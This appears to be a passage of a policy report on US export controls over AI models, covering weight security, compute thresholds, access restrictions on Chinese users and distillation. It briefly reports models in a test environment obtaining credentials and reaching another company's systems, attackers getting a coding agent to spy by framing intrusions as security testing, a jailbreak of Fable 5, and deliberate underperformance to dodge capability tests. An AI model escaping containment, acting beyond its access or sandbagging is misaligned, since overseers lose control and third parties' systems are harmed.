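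A developer's own models can also be a security risk. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an evaluation environment it believed was isolated had obtained credentials and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. This was a failure to contain models during testing rather than a theft of weights, but it is a reason for caution about any developer's assurance that its weights are secure.

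Outsiders cannot easily tell whether weight security is working. Smuggled chips show up in prices and shipping records, but a stolen model running privately in a government laboratory might leave no public trace, and even its developer may not know about the theft. Policymakers who rely on closed weights staying secure would need independent tests of developers' defences, including those of US developers.

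### Training compute as a measure of ability

Regulators who restrict weights also have to decide which models are worth controlling. BIS called the number of training operations "a reasonable proxy" for performance, citing research that found models of a given design generally improve with more computing power. It said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

Basing the licence requirement on training compute has practical advantages. Developers plan their computing budgets before training starts, so they know early on whether a model will need a licence. A test of the model's abilities can't be run until there is a model to test, and a developer that wants to avoid a licence could deliberately make its model do badly.

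But the relationship between operations and ability keeps changing. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 come to:

2.8 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with one twenty-fifth of the computation set as the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, the near-frontier model that DeepSeek released five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. R1 would have been exempt anyway because its weights were open, but a closed American model made in the same way would also have needed no licence.

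Specialised models are an even bigger problem for a compute threshold. BIS justified the control partly by warning that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons, but such a model could be far smaller than a general-purpose chatbot. For this reason, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. 4E091 had no lower threshold for such models.

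Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argued that the relationship between computing power and risk was too uncertain and changeable to support fixed thresholds. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but only as a first filter for selecting models to examine more closely. On that view, 4E091 relied too heavily on its threshold, since crossing it triggered a licence requirement without any test of what the model could do. BIS did use benchmarks for the moving threshold, but only to measure the best open model, and then converted the result back into operations. A developer with better unpublished methods could have stayed below *N* and still had a more capable model than the best open one.

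### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control widely useful software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition, and American companies could freely export only weakened versions, usually with 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

Stronger encryption software spread abroad despite the export rules. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charges. Supporters also printed PGP's source code in books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

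American companies complained that they were losing foreign customers to competitors who could sell stronger encryption products. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. In 1996 a federal court held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most strong encryption products after a one-time review.

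The control list still covers many encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits, with long exemptions for products such as smart cards and mobile phones. BIS also kept some published encryption software under its authority unless the publisher notifies the government. With that rule, BIS narrowed the general exclusion for published material, which protects open weights. Because the exclusion is a regulation, BIS could narrow it again, subject to any challenge in court.

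Closed weights are easier to control than encryption, though people who expect controls on weights to fail often point to this history. The mathematics behind PGP was public, and a good programmer anywhere could write an equivalent on an ordinary computer. Reconstructing a frontier model's weights from a published paper would require a great deal of data and thousands of chips. The weights would also be hard to print. With one character for each 4-bit weight and 3,000 characters a page, the 2.8-trillion-weight model would fill more than 900 million pages.

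The software industry was the most powerful opponent of encryption export controls in the 1990s because companies had to give customers a copy of their software, so an export ban prevented foreign sales. A closed-model developer can sell tokens abroad while keeping the weights at home, so its interests largely align with the government's.

Most of these differences disappear with open weights. The developer wants people to copy the file, a foreign competitor may offer an equivalent, and a ban on publication would invite a lawsuit like Bernstein's. The outcome might differ because people write source code for other people to read, which isn't true of a model's trillions of weights.

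## Restricting access to hosted models

A developer that keeps its model weights private can still choose whether to sell tokens to Chinese customers. No general US rule requires either choice, so most of the restrictions in force in late 2026 are terms of service written by the companies. The government is publicly known to have intervened by formal order only once, in June 2026. The order was meant to exclude foreigners, but no customer anywhere could use Anthropic's Fable 5 for almost three weeks.

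### OpenAI's block on Chinese traffic

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, but until mid-2024 developers there could still send requests to its API. That June the company warned users by email that it would block more of this traffic from 9 July. OpenAI's list of supported countries and regions had 188 entries, according to Yicai Global's *OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*. The list did not include mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, North Korea, Iran or Russia, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).

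OpenAI gave little explanation beyond wanting to enforce its own list. According to ChinaTalk's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, the block mostly affected developers whose apps passed users' questions to OpenAI's models, along with Chinese developers who were training models on OpenAI's answers.

OpenAI's block on China did not affect everyone there, because Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. A Microsoft spokesperson said at the time that nothing had changed for "eligible customers" in China, who reached the models in data centres outside the country, OODA Loop reported. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* describes narrower access, with Hong Kong customers keeping Azure while Microsoft gave mainland users a guide to moving to its Chinese partner, 21Vianet. Both accounts could be right if "eligible" meant larger companies, in which case a start-up could have lost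 a model that a large company kept using. ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found that Azure went on serving business clients from offshore data centres.

Chinese developers moved quickly to recruit the stranded customers. Baidu and Zhipu each offered them 50 million free tokens, and Alibaba Cloud offered 22 million. If the parcel company answered a million questions a day at 1,000 tokens each, 50 million tokens would last only 72 minutes. A small developer answering 500 questions a day could use the same amount for more than three months, long enough to rewrite an app and get used to the new supplier.

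### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms also excluded China, but the company acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that Chinese companies kept using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation controlled through its ownership from an unsupported region, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in those regions.

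Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what the people who work there want. It also worried that Chinese customers would use its models to develop competing ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, so the company was applying to itself a policy it wanted from the government. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the rule could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions.

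Anthropic's restriction was new in using ownership as the test. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had introduced its own block a year earlier.

Indirect ownership can be hard to count. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Jakarta. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 36 per cent of the Jakarta firm, below the limit. But the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, which controls the firm. Anthropic did not explain whether it multiplies shares or traces control through each company, although its broader wording about control would probably cover this case either way. It is less clear whether that wording covers a joint venture that a Chinese and a Malaysian company own equally.

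By June 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its models available in China, including Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2026). Google did not offer its Gemini API there either when ChinaTalk looked, though customers still seemed able to reach it through other companies. These restrictions on the American side are mostly imposed by the companies rather than the US government. The Chinese government also restricts access. It has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, but its internet filters block Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini too.

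### What each check can establish

To enforce these terms, a provider has to work out who is on the other end of a connection. It has four main kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it can establish | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The country a connection appears to come from | Subsidiaries abroad; users who route traffic through another country |
| Payment | The name and country attached to a card or bank account | Customers whose bills a foreign affiliate or reseller pays |
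| Identity | That a real person, with a certain nationality if the document is a passport, opened the account | Anyone else who later uses the account; the person's undisclosed employer |
| Ownership | Who owns the customer according to company records | Hidden owners; minority owners who are really in charge |

The parcel company would fail a location check if it connected from Shenzhen. Its Singapore subsidiary would pass location and payment checks, and its Singaporean manager would pass an identity check. Only the ownership check would show that the customer was Chinese, provided the records were accurate.

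None of the four gives the provider any information about its customer's own customers. When a company builds an app on an API, every request reaches the provider from the company's servers, wherever the user is. Even a company that wants to cooperate may not know where the requests originate. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who got OpenAI's warning in 2024 and tried to comply. The developer ran several projects, each with its own API key (the password a program uses to identify itself), and couldn't tell which one was carrying the forbidden traffic.

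Cloud platforms make it harder to restrict access. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, and a customer may have signed up with one of those platforms years before it wanted a model. If the platform checks only the customer's location, Anthropic's ownership rule does little to restrict sales through it. To exclude Chinese companies, a provider needs its resellers to apply the same ownership test and to require their own customers to apply it.

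A provider of hosted models can also monitor what customers do with them, while a chip seller cannot monitor how its chips are used. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers presented the work to the model as defensive security testing, and it then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The group was able to get an account despite the ban on China, but Anthropic detected the campaign.

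### How much Chinese use continues

Nobody has published a reliable count of Chinese users of American models, but the available evidence suggests there are many. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens* describes Anthropic as the company with the most rigorous location blocking, yet reports that sellers have openly offered access to Claude on Chinese e-commerce apps since 2025. Some accounts that reach China through intermediaries are also used for distillation.

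The closest thing to a measurement is Singapore's use of Claude per person, which was the highest in the world in April 2026. Chinese customers connecting through Singapore probably account for part of this, but the city's banks, software firms and regional offices of multinationals may too. Like the location check, the figure relies on where connections appear to come from, so it counts Chinese traffic that appears to come from Los Angeles as American.

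Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said that the company uses a changing range of detection systems, including identity verification, and works to disrupt the networks that relay access into China. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that programmers there are still keen on Claude and go to a good deal of trouble to use it.

That trouble is minor for a programmer, who can replace a lost account within a day. But the parcel company can't promise its customers a chatbot that may disappear overnight, and its lawyers would have a hard time explaining the arrangement to an auditor. The companies' restrictions are therefore likely to keep American models out of large, visible Chinese products but do much less to stop individuals and spies. Someone designing a policy to limit dangerous abilities would want nearly the opposite.

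### The directive of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its preview of a model called Mythos to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government such models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

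A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government heard about it.

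At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

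The order allowed American citizens to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

A rough calculation shows that the company had little choice. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If there were 200 million users, and software could somehow have determined the nationality of 98 per cent of them immediately, staff would still have had to review 4 million cases. At ten minutes per case, finishing within 90 minutes would have required about 444,000 people.

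Anthropic complied and objected on the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do that too. Anthropic argued that applying such a standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process grounded in technical facts.

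### The partial exemption and the return of Fable 5

On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published. They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether the department had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to stop, and who would decide when access could resume.

On 26 June, the day they had set for a reply, Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the requirement for Fable 5, so for a few days only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in use. Mythos 5 probably came back first because Anthropic already knew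 exactly who was using it.

Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that his letter ended it for all exports, including deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

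In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but the filter stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic had by then tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic has an interest in the results, but its tests are the most detailed evidence published. If the tests are right, a Chinese company was already supplying everything the directive denied China.

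### Whether an API reply is an export

The directive regulated a service under rules written for items. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asked whether the export was the weights, the act of running the model, or the ability itself.

The weights are the weakest candidate for an export, since nobody outside the company receives them. The model's reply is a stronger candidate, because text sent abroad is a transmission like any other. Most replies, such as an update on a parcel's location, contain nothing the EAR control, but detailed know-how for a controlled weapon could be controlled technology, whether a person or a model wrote it. A control on replies would therefore depend on what each one contained, and would not justify blocking access to a whole model.

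The June letter went further, according to Mayer Brown, and treated access to the model as a "release" of controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter did not identify that item. BIS had also reached the opposite conclusion about remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on its website when the letter went out.

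The Commerce Department cited two sources of authority. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that they believe this section requires. The second is § 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for that concern, given what the models could reportedly do, but calls it unprecedented to use § 744.22 to require licences for all foreigners, presumably including the intelligence services of allies such as Britain.

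A court may never decide the matter on these facts. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers, but the directive was no longer in force within days. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also do better by negotiating. That may be sound commercial advice, but if every company follows it, BIS can keep using a power that no court has ruled on.

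BIS could give a future control a firmer legal basis. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category in the control list for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Developers could then at least read the technical threshold. It would still be unclear whether API access counts as a release, unless Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act or a similar law.

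### How the order reached Anthropic's own staff

Applying the deemed-export rule to Anthropic's foreign staff makes some sense for an engineer who works directly on a model's code and could take valuable knowledge back to their home country. An employee who only prompts the model is in the same position as any other API customer, so the same doubts apply.

Earlier officials had avoided this problem. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that the administration had generally exempted controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of the effect on American business. Even the AI Diffusion Rule had a waiver for permanent employees. The first June letter had no such waiver, so it shut out some of the people who had built the model and kept it running. The second letter restored their access to Mythos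 5.

The letter is unpublished, and it is not certain who counted as foreign. Anthropic referred to "foreign nationals", Mayer Brown to "foreign persons", and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) to non-citizen employees. The EAR ordinarily exempt permanent residents, so the wording could determine whether the order covers a Chinese-born researcher with a green card. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China.

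### The government's case and its critics

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the directive before a House committee in July. Members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House shortly before the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, makes such assessments. No other department had formally reviewed the letter, because the law does not require such a review for letters of this kind.

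The best argument for acting this way is speed. If a jailbreak exposes a model that can break into hospitals and power grids, officials can't wait three months for public comments. Hoefer, who is otherwise wary of the directive, thinks critics underrate this point, because a government that waits for proof may act too late. Although a provider can shut off a hosted model in minutes, attackers will still know about any software flaws they have already used it to find.

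Anthropic had also spent months telling people how dangerous the model was. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you.

How far this justifies the June letter depends on facts that are not public. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, and CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. That would make a Friday evening deadline hard to defend. But a press report suggested that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer notes that the report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. If the report was true, § 744.22 was a much more natural tool, though officials could have named China instead of the whole world. Froman's *Myths,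 Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* repeats another story, without endorsing it, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without asking the White House.

Critics mostly attacked the order's breadth and secrecy. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the same administration, called it "cartoonish" to favour selling advanced chips to China while denying Britain access to the best models. Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban covered foreign AI safety institutes and cyber defenders. Britain's own institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

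Over lunch at the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned President Trump about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch." The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were also at the table. Macron said such a cutoff would damage the American companies as well as the economies building on their models, National Law Review reports. Businesses in allied countries had just lost access with no warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, no contractual remedy. Anyone combining this restriction with others would also need to consider the wider harm to alliances.

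The episode did give BIS leverage. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary scheme. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would release its new GPT-5.6 models first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. According to National Law Review, it also reportedly agreed to let officials approve certain customers. Companies are therefore under pressure to join the scheme, even though it is nominally voluntary.

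### Building customer checks in advance

The directive failed as a selective measure because it drew a line that Anthropic had no means of finding. Whoever wants to deny hosted models to China has to decide what makes a customer Chinese, and then make sure that providers collect the relevant facts before an emergency. The rules so far have used different tests, with very different results:

| User | OpenAI's 2024 location block | Anthropic's 2025 rules | June 2026 directive |
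|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel company in Shenzhen | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Its subsidiary in Singapore | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen with a work visa at a Boston hospital | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| British bank in London | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| US citizen visiting Shenzhen | Barred | Barred | Unclear |

Restricting access by ownership and location suits a policy aimed at China better than restricting it by nationality, because it covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but not a Chinese citizen who works at a hospital outside China. Nationality is also hard to check in the United States, where many citizens have no passport and an ordinary driving licence doesn't show citizenship.

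Any such system reduces users' privacy. After the directive, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. It had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and it admitted that this carried "real costs" with customers. A provider that also stores millions of passport scans gives hackers another reason to attack it. Some people with good reasons to use a model, such as a Chinese dissident in Berlin, will not want their name attached to every question.

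Checks also take time, and much of the work falls on the provider's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that might call a restricted model, including tools that switch to the newest version automatically, and to work out which employees could reach it. A bank has a compliance department to do this, but a ten-person firm with a Canadian programmer and one shared API key may choose another supplier instead, and suppliers of open-weight models don't check users' nationality.

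Providers can limit these costs by reserving the strictest checks for their most dangerous models. In 2026 Anthropic announced that it was extending its programme for defensive use of Mythos to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Spending 20 hours vetting each one would take 3,000 hours, or less than two years' work for one person. A provider couldn't do this for 200 million users of a general chatbot, but it could ask companies for ownership details when they open an account and let individuals verify their identity if they want the strongest model. While they wait, customers could use a weaker model such as Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept running throughout June.

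## Preventing outputs from being used as training data

A customer that passes every identity and ownership check can still use the answers it buys to train its own model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms of service when the new model would compete with theirs. The restriction is hard to enforce because an answer bought for training looks like any other answer.

### How distillation works

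Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the one they are training the student. They collect questions that test a skill they want the student to learn, such as fixing software bugs, and send them to the teacher. They check the answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works, and throw out the bad ones. Then they train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, adjusting its weights as in ordinary training. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems itself and the training software reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

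The number of outputs used for training can be small. In a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train an Alibaba model, according to a Reuters review that NDTV published in November 2026.

The student gets none of the teacher's weights. In the original form of distillation, the student learned from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, but an API doesn't reveal enough for that. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, makes this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A student of Claude or GPT therefore learns only from finished text.

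Distillation works best for transferring narrow skills and step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than the original could match its range of abilities.

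A token sale is therefore partly a transfer of technology, but how much it transfers depends on what the customer asks. If the parcel company answered a million questions a day, it would collect 13 million exchanges in 13 days, as many as in the largest campaign Anthropic has reported. It could use them to train a good parcel chatbot, but they would be of little use for training anything else.

### What the American companies reported

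In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the total down:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data that led to particular researchers |
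| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, agents that operate software | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of MiniMax's product plans |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

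Outsiders can't check any of this because Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the records. Anthropic also has two interests in the matter, since the three companies are its competitors and it has long supported chip controls. In the same post, it argued that Chinese successes don't show that those controls are failing, because they depend in significant part on American models.

Even if the numbers are right, the companies may not have benefited equally. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, and may have been the work of a small team unknown to most of the company. He takes the other two totals more seriously.

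OpenAI first complained in early 2025, when it suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the reasoning of OpenAI's models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's researchers disputed this in a paper later in 2025. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China. Google reported an attack on Gemini the same month, but it involved only 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

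### What a campaign might cost

Anthropic didn't say how long MiniMax's exchanges were or what the company paid for them. As an illustration, suppose each answer was 2,000 tokens long and cost $15 per million tokens:

13 million × 2,000 = 26 billion tokens

26,000 million × $15 per million = $390,000

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million for the final training runs of the models it released. The illustrative bill is less than a thousandth of the cost of those final runs.

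The answers may have been much longer, because coding agents produce a lot of text. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax 130 billion to 325 billion tokens for roughly $2 million to $5 million. The upper cost is close to what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, so answers from a leading model aren't necessarily a trivial expense for a frugal developer. The developer must also pay for its own staff, experiments and training.

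Training on the answers takes little computing power. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each token and each weight in use. R1 uses 37 billion weights at a time, so one pass through 26 billion tokens with a model of that kind would take:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 26 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.8 × 10²¹ operations

A cluster of 758 H100s, about the size at which the remote access rule begins to apply, would finish the training in just over five hours at the efficiency assumed earlier. Even training on 325 billion tokens would take less than three days. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. This argument is much more convincing for the reinforcement learning that follows distillation than for distillation itself.

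### The September 2026 advisory

The US government made its own accusation in April 2026, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He wrote that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation in much more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

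The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of the data.

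Release dates cast doubt on some of the agencies' claims. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after DeepSeek had released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates would still be wrong. They also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks that Fable 5, which first came out in June 2026, arrived too late to have had much effect on K3.

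The agencies may have secret evidence that resolves these doubts. Their published evidence can support the claim that the companies bought a great many answers, but not that distillation is the core of their work, because showing that would require knowing what else went into each model. Before the advisory, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, conceded that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company.

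Few of the accused companies replied. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reported that Moonshot declined to comment to AFP.

China's Commerce Ministry answered for them. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, complained that the agencies had provided no evidence.

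The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start one stage of training its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights and allows this use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models this way, even by other Americans.

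### The Chinese documents and the July talks

Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents by Chinese authors, who had no reason to help Washington. It found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

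These records prove that Chinese developers train on American output. They provide much less evidence about the secret campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies described, because developers don't usually publish research about using fraudulent accounts. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but they don't tell anyone to distil American models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that some Chinese researchers have military uses in mind.

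American and Chinese officials had already discussed the issue privately, at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where the conduct was theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. The offer committed Beijing to little, because it isn't clear that distillation is theft even under American law.

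Chinese developers seem more concerned than their government. Reuters reports that some have asked the industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

### Whether a developer could sue

Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, goes through the claims an American developer could bring and finds that none is enough alone:

| Claim | What the developer must show | Main difficulty |
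|---|---|---|
| Copyright | That it owns the answers | US law requires a human author |
| Trade secrets | That someone took a secret by improper means | Any customer can read the answers |
| Breach of contract | That the buyer accepted the terms and broke them | The terms don't bind someone who got the answers second-hand |
| Computer fraud | That the buyer had no authority to use the system | A paying customer with a valid account does |

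The trade secret claim is more promising than it first appears. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants hired a hacker to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, then built a competing service. Although anyone could look up a single quote, a federal appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to copy more than a person feasibly could by hand could be improper. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are on a similar scale. The comparison is imperfect because APIs are meant for software that sends many requests, and the provider has agreed to answer them.

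A developer can sue more easily when fraud is involved. Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese-owned companies, so the accounts it described in February weren't allowed, whatever their owners did with the answers. To win, a developer would still have to prove who controlled the accounts, and it might have trouble collecting damages from a company with few assets outside China.

### Detection and altered answers

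Providers look for accounts that seem to act together and send large volumes of similar requests about a few skills. This pattern can show that someone is collecting answers systematically, but not what they do with the answers. A company testing a chatbot before launch may also send thousands of nearly identical questions.

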